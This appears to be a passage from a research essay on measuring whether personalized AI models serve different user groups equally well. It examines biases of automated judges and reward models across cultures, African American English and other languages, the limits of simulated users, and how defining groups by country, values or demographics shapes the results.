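In a version for adherence, several judges would score all the responses to users from each group. The users would need to share criteria, because judges can also be unusually strict on particular criteria. In the hate speech study, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item showed this. The models applied the general label "hate speech" readily but were less likely than people to say that a comment dehumanized someone. For example, 65% of people said that a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanizing,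 compared with 22% of the language models. If one group of users mostly asks for bluntness and another for brevity, a judge that is strict about bluntness will seem strict with the first group.

The study would also need human ratings from every group to set the values of θ, ideally from the users who received the responses, and a record of what the judge could see, since dialect or a profile in the prompt can reveal a user's group. Detecting a penalty of 0.5 logits with 80% probability takes about 280 independent pass/fail scores per group when the pass rate is around 70%. That figure treats the human estimates of quality as exact, so a real study would need more scores.

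### Judges and raters in five African communities

No study of this kind exists for adherence, but studies have compared automated judges with human raters from different cultures. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) generated 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, about 40 for each of five communities. Members of each community scored its stories from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted local life, and five language models scored them on the same scale.

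| Community | Human raters | Average human score | Correlation of judges with humans | Average error of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

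The judges did well on the Luo stories by both measures. On the AmaXhosa stories, three of the five judges had average errors of four points or less, but none ranked the stories reliably. With about 40 stories, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.47 to pass the study's corrected significance test, so the judges may still have agreed weakly with the raters. Only two AmaXhosa raters scored the stories, and their disagreements with each other would also lower the correlations.

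Every automated judge scored the Xichangana stories between 60 and 70, but local readers gave them 24.5. These readers objected to Portuguese that sounded Brazilian, and one pointed out that nobody would wear a hat to a medical consultation. Automated judges may miss such problems. *JuICE* (2026) had native speakers mark cultural and linguistic errors in long responses written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. No judge found more than 48% of these errors, and the six best judges found only 19 to 31% of those classed as missing cultural context. A judge that misses errors will give scores that are too high, which fits the Xichangana result.

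But the four Xichangana raters may also have been stricter than the raters elsewhere. Each community rated only its own stories, so the data can't distinguish a lenient judge from strict raters. The Xichangana stories were also the only ones in Portuguese. Their raters agreed poorly about which stories were better, partly because they disliked nearly all of them, and this poor agreement limits how well any judge's scores could correlate with theirs.

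### Two reliable pools that disagree

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared how two groups of raters judge the same things. Their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, each with a question that people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in mainland China.

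Five American and five Chinese raters answered the questions. Raters within each pool agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The correlation between the pools was −0.12. The two pools agreed on which culture an image showed, so they differed in their evaluations and not in what they recognized. The researchers had chosen many items to divide the pools, so that correlation doesn't estimate how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

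Six language models then acted as judges. On images of American culture, their average error was 0.87 points against the American pool and 1.10 against the Chinese pool. On images of Chinese culture, it was 1.83 against the American pool and 0.94 against the Chinese pool. Much of this comes from the judges rarely giving low scores. They gave a score of 2 or below to only 10 to 24% of the 213 items that the American pool scored that low. The Chinese pool gave higher scores than the American pool on most of the disputed items, so a judge that avoids low scores will be closer to the Chinese pool even without favouring Chinese taste.

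Lee and colleagues argue that the judges also default to one culture's norms. When told to answer as an American, five of the six still leaned toward the Chinese pool on Chinese images. But this lean could arise because the judges still gave too few low scores. Even under the most effective American instructions, they gave low scores to only 22 to 27% of the items the American pool disliked. Showing the judges five example ratings from one of the pools didn't help either, as they gave more 5s but no more 1s and 2s.

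If a judge tends not to give low scores for adherence, its scores would be least accurate where a model serves users worst. If the focal group gets more of the really bad responses and the judge scores them all at 3, the gap looks smaller than it is.

### What a pooled human sample conceals

Developers usually check a judge against one pooled sample of human ratings. In the African study, GPT-5.5 had average errors of +3 for Hausa, 0 for AmaXhosa, −15 for Kikuyu, −4 for Luo and +36 for Xichangana. These errors average +4, which makes the judge look well calibrated. Subtracting four points from every score would leave scores 32 points too high for Xichangana stories and 19 points too low for Kikuyu stories.

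Pooling can also hide poor ranking in a small group. Suppose a judge agrees with human raters on 85% of 900 responses to the reference group but only 55% of 100 responses to the focal group. Its overall agreement is 82%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the problem in the focal group.

With raters like those in VOIR DIRE, the pooled score may not match any rater's score. If the American raters give an image 2 and the Chinese raters give it 4, the pooled score is 3. A judge that gives it 3 matches the pooled score but is one point away from every rater.

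### Shifts, narrow scales and lost rankings

How much a developer can correct depends on the kind of error. Suppose human raters score three responses 2, 5 and 8, and three automated judges score the same responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2 | 5 | 8 | |
| Judge A | 4 | 7 | 10 | Subtract 2 |
| Judge B | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stretch the scale around 5 |
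| Judge C | 5 | 8 | 2 | None |

Judge C has the same average as the human raters, so a check for severity would pass it. But it puts the responses in the wrong order, and rescaling its scores can't fix this because they don't contain the information needed to recover the right order. If a judge makes this error for only one group, a developer who uses its scores to choose between two versions of a model may pick the version that serves that group worse.

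In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured both kinds of error in essay grading. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores constant shifts.

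Sunkavalli then corrected each judge by its average error on a sample of human-scored essays. The typical error (root mean square) fell from 191 points to 167 with a sample of ten essays and to 160 with a hundred. Stretching the scale as well lowered it to 154, which isn't clearly better. For one of the most severe judges, the share of essays that wrongly failed a 600-point cutoff dropped from 56% to 10%, but another 16% now wrongly passed. Some of the remaining error may come from the human scores, since each essay had only one and the graders' consistency is unknown.

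A judge that uses too narrow a range of scores can look biased toward a group. Suppose a judge moves every score halfway toward 5. If true adherence averages 8 in the reference group and 4 in the focal group, the judge's averages will be 6.5 and 4.5. It is 1.5 points too harsh with the reference group and 0.5 too generous with the focal group, even though equally good responses get the same score in both. The Rasch model above assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality, so this narrowing would show up as differential rater functioning. The right correction is to stretch the scale for everyone rather than adjust each group separately. Sunkavalli found clear signs of such narrowing on two of four sets of English essays, none on a third, and the opposite pattern on the fourth, so developers have to check for it on their own criteria.

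*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for telling these cases apart. It first tests whether the judge's estimates of response quality stay stable under trivial changes to its prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. None of the seven judges tested was stable and precise enough on every criterion. The procedure compares the judge with people only after this check. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates rose steadily with the human scores, though at different rates, which points to a difference in how they use the scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or even fell as human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were measuring something else.

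Running this procedure separately for each user group would show whether a judge that works for the reference group also ranks the focal group's responses properly. It is less suited to detecting a constant shift in scores. Choi and colleagues describe one of their measures as a sign of leniency, but they fit the model separately to each judge and to the human raters, and each fit assumes that quality averages about zero. If a judge gave every response one extra point, its thresholds would therefore absorb most of the change, and its quality estimates would hardly move.

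Good overall agreement also does little to predict which responses a judge will get wrong. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to human and automated ratings of 1,600 news summaries, then measured how far each summary's ratings strayed from the models' predictions. The quality estimates from expert raters and the larger judges had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of their deviations had a rank correlation of only 0.09. The judges' ratings were especially erratic on whether a summary was faithful to its source. A human sample that covers only the criteria people find difficult could therefore miss the criteria on which the judge fails.

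### A human-rated sample in every group

The most useful remedy is to have people from each group rate some of that group's responses, then estimate the judge's shift and ranking accuracy for each group. If the judge ranks responses accurately, the developer can correct the shift and use the judge for the remaining responses. If it ranks them poorly, as with the AmaXhosa stories, human raters have to do more of the scoring. Ochieng and colleagues similarly recommend validating judges in each community before relying on them.

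The samples can be fairly small, but comparing groups takes more ratings than correcting the judge's scores for one group. Suppose the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale. With 30 ratings per group, the estimated shift for each group has a standard error of 2.7 points. The difference between two groups' shifts has a standard error of 3.9 points, which gives a margin of error of almost eight points. With 100 ratings per group, the margin is about four points.

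Developers also have to repeat the calibration whenever the judge changes. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who scored one group's responses before such an update and another's afterwards would find a large gap even if the model served both groups equally well. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

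Even if a judge is calibrated to match each group's raters on average, scores may not be comparable across groups. Subtracting about 40 points from the judges' Xichangana scores would make them match the local average of 24.5, but comparing that with the Kikuyu average of 76.2 only makes sense if raters in both communities use the scale the same way. To check this, all groups could rate a few of the same sample responses, as with anchoring vignettes, provided that they interpret those responses the same way.

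### Separate reports and panels of judges

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool of raters separately and treating the difference as a property of the judge. This takes little extra work once the ratings exist, and it prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. It doesn't show which pool a judge should match. The standard for personalized alignment is the individual user, who may disagree with most people in their own pool. A separate figure for each group is therefore still an average over different preferences.

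Panels of judges are popular because averaging can reduce the errors of individual models, but whether it does depends on how those errors are related. In the African study, the five judges' average errors on the Luo stories were −6, −4, +1, +4 and +6, so a panel of all five would have been off by only 0.2 points. On the Xichangana stories the errors were +36, +38, +44, +45 and +45, so the panel would have been about 42 points too high, worse than either of the two best judges alone. In terms of the Rasch model, averaging over judges replaces their β values for a group with their mean, which is close to zero only if some judges are too strict and others too lenient.

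Judges can also disagree so much that the verdict depends on which judges are used. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess responses in six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice in fields such as finance unsafe, unlike the other judges. When the researchers translated a response, the judges' verdicts were least reliable on cultural sensitivity. GPT-4o mini's verdicts on the cultural sensitivity of advice in these fields never changed between languages, apparently because it gave every response the same verdict.

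A developer can send human raters the responses that a panel of automated judges disagrees on. But this would not have worked for the Xichangana stories, because the five judges' average scores were within nine points of each other.

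## Dialect and language as a source of false or hidden gaps

Judges that agree with each other may also react in the same way to how a user writes. Many African Americans speak African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar. In AAE, "you be explaining too much" means the assistant usually explains too much. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, call this form habitual "be". A model that takes this as a complaint about the latest reply may shorten that reply and then go back to long ones, missing the user's lasting preference for short answers.

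If AAE speakers get lower adherence scores than speakers of mainstream American English, the model may have misunderstood their requests, understood them but answered worse, or answered well and received a low score because of the dialect.

### A crossed design

An experiment can separate these cases by varying the request, the response and the scorer independently. Someone who speaks both mainstream English and AAE writes the same request in each, and other speakers check that the two versions mean the same thing. The model answers each version. Writers then put both answers into both varieties without changing the content, which gives four texts. An automated judge, a group of AAE speakers and a group of mainstream speakers score all four texts alongside the mainstream English request. The table shows hypothetical scores from 0 to 10.

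| Request the model answered | Variety of the answer | Judge | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Mainstream | AAE | 6.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| AAE | Mainstream | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| AAE | AAE | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

To test whether the model serves AAE requests worse, the analyst compares its answers to the mainstream and AAE versions of the request, with both answers in the same dialect. AAE speakers rate the answer to the mainstream request 8.0 and the answer to the AAE request 7.0. Since the answers share a dialect, the gap comes from their content and is impact.

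To find out whether the judge is biased against AAE answers, the analyst compares its scores for the same answer written in AAE and in mainstream English. The judge scores the AAE version 1.5 points lower, while AAE speakers rate both versions equally, so the judge is biased. If AAE speakers also rated the AAE version 1.5 points lower, the judge's scores would match their preference. Mainstream English speakers rate the AAE version half a point lower, so a developer who compared the judge only with them would underestimate its bias as 1 point.

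An ordinary evaluation might compare only the top and bottom rows, where the judge's scores are 8.0 and 5.5. Only one point of that 2.5-point gap is real. If the judge instead scored AAE answers one point too high, both rows would show 8.0 and the evaluation would miss the model's failure.

Two additional steps test for the remaining faults. Showing the judge the same answer with each version of the request tests whether the judge misreads requests in African American English (AAE). Asking the model to restate the user's preference, and having AAE speakers check the restatement, tests whether the model answered worse because it misunderstood the request or despite understanding it.

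Each contrast compares scores from the same scorer, so a judge's overall severity and a group of speakers' general tendency to give high ratings both cancel out. No published study appears to have run the whole design, but several have run parts of it.

### Reward models and the same text in two varieties

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 cases, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They converted both prompts and responses into African American English (AAE) with software that applies grammar and spelling rules. All 17 models picked the better response less often in the AAE version. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 models. In one case the software turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?". One reward model preferred a refusal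 for the original question but preferred a response that gave a PIN for the AAE version.

Lower accuracy means that the reward models rank responses less reliably in AAE, and adjusting for severity can't fix that. Some of the drop may come from the conversion software, because a clumsy conversion can make the better response harder to recognize. Mire and colleagues assume that people's original preferences still hold after conversion. Without new ratings from AAE speakers, it isn't clear how much less accurate a human reader would have been on the converted texts.

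They also compared the scores of the same response in the two varieties. Every reward model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations after a mainstream prompt and by 0.34 to 0.85 after an AAE prompt, so the dialect of the prompt made little difference. Training a model on such rewards will push it towards mainstream English whichever variety the user writes in.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed only the request. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to reasoning problems written in both varieties, and eight of them gave the two versions significantly different average scores. But the direction depended on the task:

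| Type of problem | Mainstream score minus AAE score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The direction of the gap changed between tasks for every reward model, so no single correction works. Adding 0.43 to every score for an AAE request would close the gap for algorithms but widen the opposite gap for planning from 0.14 to 0.57. The correction would also go out of date. One model's average gap went from 0.41 in favour of mainstream English to 0.19 in favour of AAE after its developers trained it further to follow instructions. All these differences are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation within a task, and reward models with wider scales count for more in the averages, so the changes of direction are more informative than the exact sizes.

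Yang also found that language models were 3.09 percentage points less accurate on the reasoning problems in AAE than in mainstream English. Translating the text or adding random typing errors lowered accuracy by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. The reasoning problems have correct answers, so a judge's reaction to dialect can't explain the drop.

Dialect bias also depends on whether a judge sees one text at a time or two. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in AAE and the other in mainstream English. The models generally rated the mainstream tweets more favourably, and the difference was larger when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by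 about 52%. A crossed experiment should therefore present responses in the same way as the evaluation it checks.

### Judges that change their minds between languages

Similar problems arise between languages. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) introduced Judge-LS, a test built from 419 pairs of responses in which one response objectively follows an instruction better than the other. A language model translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, with instructions to keep all the mistakes. Four judges then chose the response they considered better in each version. A judge that considers only quality should choose the same response in every version.

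In other languages, the four judges made different choices than they did in English 10.7 to 14.4% of the time. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini was right in 77.9% of English comparisons and 71.7% of Chinese ones. Its figures imply that about 10% of its verdicts were right in English but wrong in Chinese, and about 4% were wrong in English but right in Chinese.

Yin also had the judges compare a good English answer with its own Chinese translation. They called it a tie in 82 to 98% of cases and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often, so these results don't mean that the judges prefer English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that most judges favour English answers when the question is in English, but that they differ widely when the question is in another language. A test of language bias should therefore vary the language of the question and the answer separately.

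The share of changed choices probably overstates the effect of language, because judges can also change their verdicts after trivial edits to a prompt. Rewording each pair in English would measure how often that happens. The translations may also have altered the quality of some responses. Yin removed 19 items flagged by an automatic check, and the share of changed choices remained between 9.1 and 13.8%, but the check covered length and numbers rather than meaning.

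A judge can pass a test like Judge-LS and still score one language higher than another, because a bonus given to both responses doesn't change which one wins. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had judges score professionally translated responses in 23 languages. Average scores for the same content differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, tended to score higher than English, French and Italian. These higher scores could hide worse service to speakers of languages with less training data.

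The shift matters most when a developer uses a fixed pass mark. One reward model picked the better response in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs, but at the same pass mark it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Separate pass marks for each language would help, but they are hard to apply when people mix languages. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, language-detection software labelled 44% of the texts as English. The acceptance rate rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

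Judges may be either too generous or too harsh in less common languages. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a judge gave averages of 0.57 and 0.51 on two criteria where a human annotator gave 0.05 on both. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found the opposite for language lessons in ten African languages, where native speakers mostly gave higher scores than the judge did. As with the Xichangana stories, the annotators may also have differed in strictness.

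### Real users and simulated ones

Many evaluations use a language model to play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on 18 retail tasks, such as exchanging an item from an order. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent running on GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated user. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks with the same agent. The American participants were white people who said they mostly used mainstream English and Black people who said they mostly used African American English (AAE).

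The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with mainstream speakers and 39.4% with AAE speakers. This difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although that group included only 22 AAE speakers. A program checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the orders and given the required information, so a judge's reaction to dialect can't explain the gap.

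A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed it. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with them, which is about right for mainstream speakers but almost 11 percentage points too high for AAE speakers. Averages can hide errors that cancel out between easy and hard tasks, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error was 11.7 percentage points for mainstream speakers and 20.3 for AAE speakers.

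Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the tasks were sorted by difficulty using the same simulated runs that produced sᵢ. If the agent failed a task in all five runs, some of that may have been bad luck, so people would tend to do better on it even if the simulation were perfect. This doesn't easily explain the difference between the two groups, since their tasks came from the same pool.

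The study also doesn't establish that dialect caused the lower success rate. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, and the researchers identified dialect from people's descriptions of their own English, not from the messages they wrote. Some failures may have had little to do with how the agent understood people. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with real users, the researchers attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone, such as through misunderstandings or incomplete requests. Rewriting AAE speakers' messages in mainstream English and checking whether the agent acts differently would show how much depends on dialect.

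Even so, the results are a strong reason not to use simulated users as evidence that a model serves different groups equally well. Simulated users, like automated judges, need to be checked against real people in each group and after every change. Switching the language model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points on the full set of 115 retail tasks. Adjusting the simulated user's behaviour can help one group at the expense of another. Simulated users were far more polite than real ones, and telling them to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for mainstream speakers by 2.4. Giving the simulated user a name and city from a particular country also had mixed effects.

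### Converted dialect and what people write

Much of the evidence on dialect comes from text that software has converted into dialect, and critics object that people don't write that way. The software that Mire and colleagues used has some support from AAE speakers, who judged each of its grammar rules acceptable in at least 91.4% of cases. They rated its spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

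Correct rules can still produce unrealistic text if the software applies them too often. De Timmerman and colleagues examined 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. A linguist looked for five well-known features, including habitual "be" and the omission of "is" or "are", and found none of them in 37 excerpts. Software that put several of these features into every request would exaggerate how often AAE speakers use them.

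Rules based on speech may also fit writing poorly. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that dialect speakers may not use the same grammar when they write exam-style questions. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports underuse rather than overuse, with rules derived from conversations applying only 22 to 62% as often in written prose as in real dialect.

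Unrealistic text can make a gap look either smaller or larger. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which models' reasoning scores fell much less when rules added AAE features to the problems than when people wrote the AAE versions. Software may therefore leave out some of what makes real AAE difficult for models. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, and all of them preferred mainstream English when the text was converted. With pairs written by people, six preferred mainstream English, nine preferred AAE, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the models may have been reacting to awkward wording in the converted text.

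The human-written pairs have problems too. Most were tweets, which the reward models scored without a prompt. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines the collection that most of the pairs came from, which Kondapally and colleagues also used. Crowdworkers had translated AAE tweets into mainstream English and were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. They often removed swear words too, although they had been told to keep most of them. The pairs therefore differ in formality and profanity as well as dialect, and a model that rates the AAE tweet as ruder may be reacting to the swearing. For this reason, Harvey and colleagues prefer to convert text using rules. They used this method to test Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and found lower-quality responses to several dialects of English.

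Asking a language model to write the dialect seems worse than either method. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT exaggerated features of Nigerian English by borrowing heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) told a model to reword prompts as a person of a given race and gender would. Another model's accuracy was 60% on the prompts in the voice of a Black woman and 70 to 75% on the other three sets. This shows that wording affects accuracy, but a model produced the wording, and it may not match how Black women write.

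The best test requests probably come from people writing what they would actually type. A developer could describe a need, such as wanting shorter answers about a lease, and ask AAE speakers to request it in their own words. Other speakers could then write an equally formal mainstream version. Converted text would still help show which grammatical features cause trouble, because the developer can change one feature at a time.

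Real messages can also hide a problem. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers switched to mainstream English in advance to get better results from language technology. If they do the same with an assistant, their adherence scores may look fine because they have done extra work to be understood. Asking people whether they changed how they wrote would help detect this.

### Whether users want replies in their own dialect

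Understanding a dialect and replying in it are different abilities. De Timmerman and colleagues found that one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was very good at detecting features of African American English (AAE) in conversations. When asked to continue the same conversations, it used at least one of these features in only 5.0% of its turns, compared with 14% of the turns people had spoken. They see this as a failure to adapt to AAE speakers, and argue that users shouldn't have to ask the model to adapt.

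Many users may not want this adaptation. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations. They tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings, such as email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones, such as text messages. Overall, they favoured having a choice. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote in AAE did no better than those that wrote in mainstream English, even among AAE speakers, but users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations.

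Poor imitations of AAE can't fully explain this reluctance. When Sandoval and colleagues gave models a few real examples to follow, Black American annotators found the results about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and not mocking. But De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which telling a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping.

In personalized alignment, the language variety of a reply is best treated like any other user preference. An evaluation could include the criterion "replies in the variety the user chose" only for users who have chosen one. If the criterion were "matches the user's dialect", a model would lose points for giving many African American English speakers the mainstream replies they want.

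The crossed design can measure these preferences if each AAE speaker scores the same answer in both varieties. The group average isn't enough, because opposite preferences can cancel out. If half the group wants AAE and half wants mainstream English, the average may show no preference, even though a model that always replies in mainstream English fails half the group.

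## Cultures, value profiles and the definition of a group

An average can be misleading in the same way for any group whose members want different things, so the result of a comparison depends on how the analyst defines the groups.

Marta, a fictional user, isn't religious but lives in a country where most people are. She asks an assistant how to celebrate her daughter's birth. An analyst could group her with other residents of her country, with people anywhere who share her values, or with users about whom the model has similar information, such as names and locations that suggest a religious family.

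### Grouping by country

If users in Marta's country get lower adherence scores than users elsewhere, and the test works equally well for both groups, the model serves people in her country worse on average. A developer would want to know this before launching a product there. But the gap doesn't show what causes it, or whether Marta is affected.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how much country matters. They gave ten commercial models 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, without any information about a user. They then compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question,

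agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person answers 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 8, agreement is 1 − 5/11, or 0.55. A person's overall score is the average over the questions that every model answered.

Country alone explained 15 to 22% of the variation in people's scores for most models and 7.3 to 27.8% across all models, so at least 72% of the variation was between people in the same country. Fifteen other characteristics, such as education, income and religion, together explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Combined with country, they explained 28 to 43%.

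Different mixes of people explain little of the difference between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the data to give every country a similar mix of the fifteen characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. The largest gap between two countries was 0.09 (Sweden and Bulgaria), while the largest gap for any other characteristic was 0.05 (Protestants and Muslims).

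More religious people generally agreed less with the models, so the models' default answers probably suit Marta better than most people around her. A developer who tried to close the country gap by moving the default towards the national average could make the model's answers fit her less well. Suppose the model answers 4 on a 0-to-10 question, most of her neighbours answer 8, and Marta answers 2. Changing the model's answer to 8 would match her neighbours but increase the gap with Marta's answer from two points to six.

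These scores measure how well a model's default fits people, which is different from adherence. A model's default answers could differ from Marta's on every question, and the model could still follow her preferences once it was given them.

A model can also reach high agreement by giving answers near the middle of the scale. If it always answers 5 on a 0-to-10 scale, it is never more than five points from anyone, so its agreement can't fall below 0.55. The two models with the highest overall agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly found that when models represented different countries, their answers for all countries were close together and near the middle on almost every dimension. Closeness to survey data therefore wasn't enough to show that a model had captured a particular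 culture.

### When local norms and personal preferences conflict

Evaluators who group users by country are also tempted to use national norms as the standard. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built PACT, a test for cases where a norm and a preference conflict. In one example, a guest in Japan would rather keep their shoes on in a home where people take them off. The model has to recommend either following the norm or allowing the preference, and neither answer is always right.

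Models differed a lot in whether they favoured the norm or the preference. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, while Llama 3.1 8B was the most willing to allow the preference. The models' choices varied by 7.8 percentage points with country, 1.0 with age and 0.7 with gender.

That comparison probably exaggerates the importance of country. The range across many countries will usually be wider than the difference between two age groups, even by chance. Each scenario is also set in a particular country, so changing the country changes the situation and the norm, whereas the researchers could change a person's age and leave everything else the same.

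Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Knowing a culture well may make its norms seem more negotiable, or people judging a foreign country may have known little about it beyond the norm stated in the question.

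The models, however, were least willing to allow a personal preference when the person came from the country where the scenario took place. Such a model would hold Marta to local religious customs more strictly than a tourist, although people from her country may well disagree about those customs. An evaluation with the criterion "respects local norms" would reward this. As with dialect, the criterion makes sense only for users who want it.

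### Grouping by measured values

Grouping by values would put Marta with secular people in other countries. A gap between value groups means the model follows some priorities less readily than others, wherever the people who hold them live.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) measured 19 values with a questionnaire in which people rate how similar they are to described individuals. From 959 Americans, they selected 152 with very different profiles. Llama 3.1 8B then answered requests for advice in which two values conflicted, such as a choice between ambition and family. A judge rated how strongly each response expressed each relevant value, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile.

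| What the model received | Average correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
| Only the values most relevant to the request | 0.372 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training for them | 0.522 |

Demographic information made almost no difference. This is good evidence that demographic categories are a poor substitute for values within one country, although the researchers chose people because their values varied unusually widely, and didn't include religion among the categories.

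Even with the best method, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value a user held most strongly. Users who put power, status or achievement first generally had correlations at the lower end. A comparison by country could easily miss this gap, because every country has such people.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these priorities go against the models' cautious, prosocial defaults. The judge could also be partly responsible. A separate judge, meant to rate only reasoning quality, gave responses based on personally focused values 3.68 out of 5 and those based on socially focused values 3.86. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it was marking down the values themselves. The ratings of value expression correlated at 0.48 with human ratings, and checking this correlation separately for each value would show whether the judge works equally well for every group.

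Grouping users by values can also miss differences in their circumstances. Marta and a secular user in Sweden may have identical value profiles, but only Marta has to tell her religious parents that there won't be a baptism. If a model gives both users advice that works in Sweden, it serves Marta worse, and an average over all secular users could hide this. A test for this would compare secular users in religious countries with secular users elsewhere.

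### Grouping by what the model is told or infers

An evaluator can also send a model the same request several times and change only the information about the user. A gap in the results shows that the model responds to that information. The user may want this, or the model may be applying a stereotype. For example, it could stereotype Marta by inferring from her name and location that she wants a baptism.

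In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict the answers of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from a demographic profile, which included information such as age, education, occupation and continent. For five models, the profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's own by 0.03 to 0.27.

The researchers then checked whether the model's answers were closer to the middle of the person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. This was true for 55 to 83% of people with those five models, and for about 50% when they used another group member's answers instead of the model's. They conclude that the models improve their average by replacing individuals with a group prototype.

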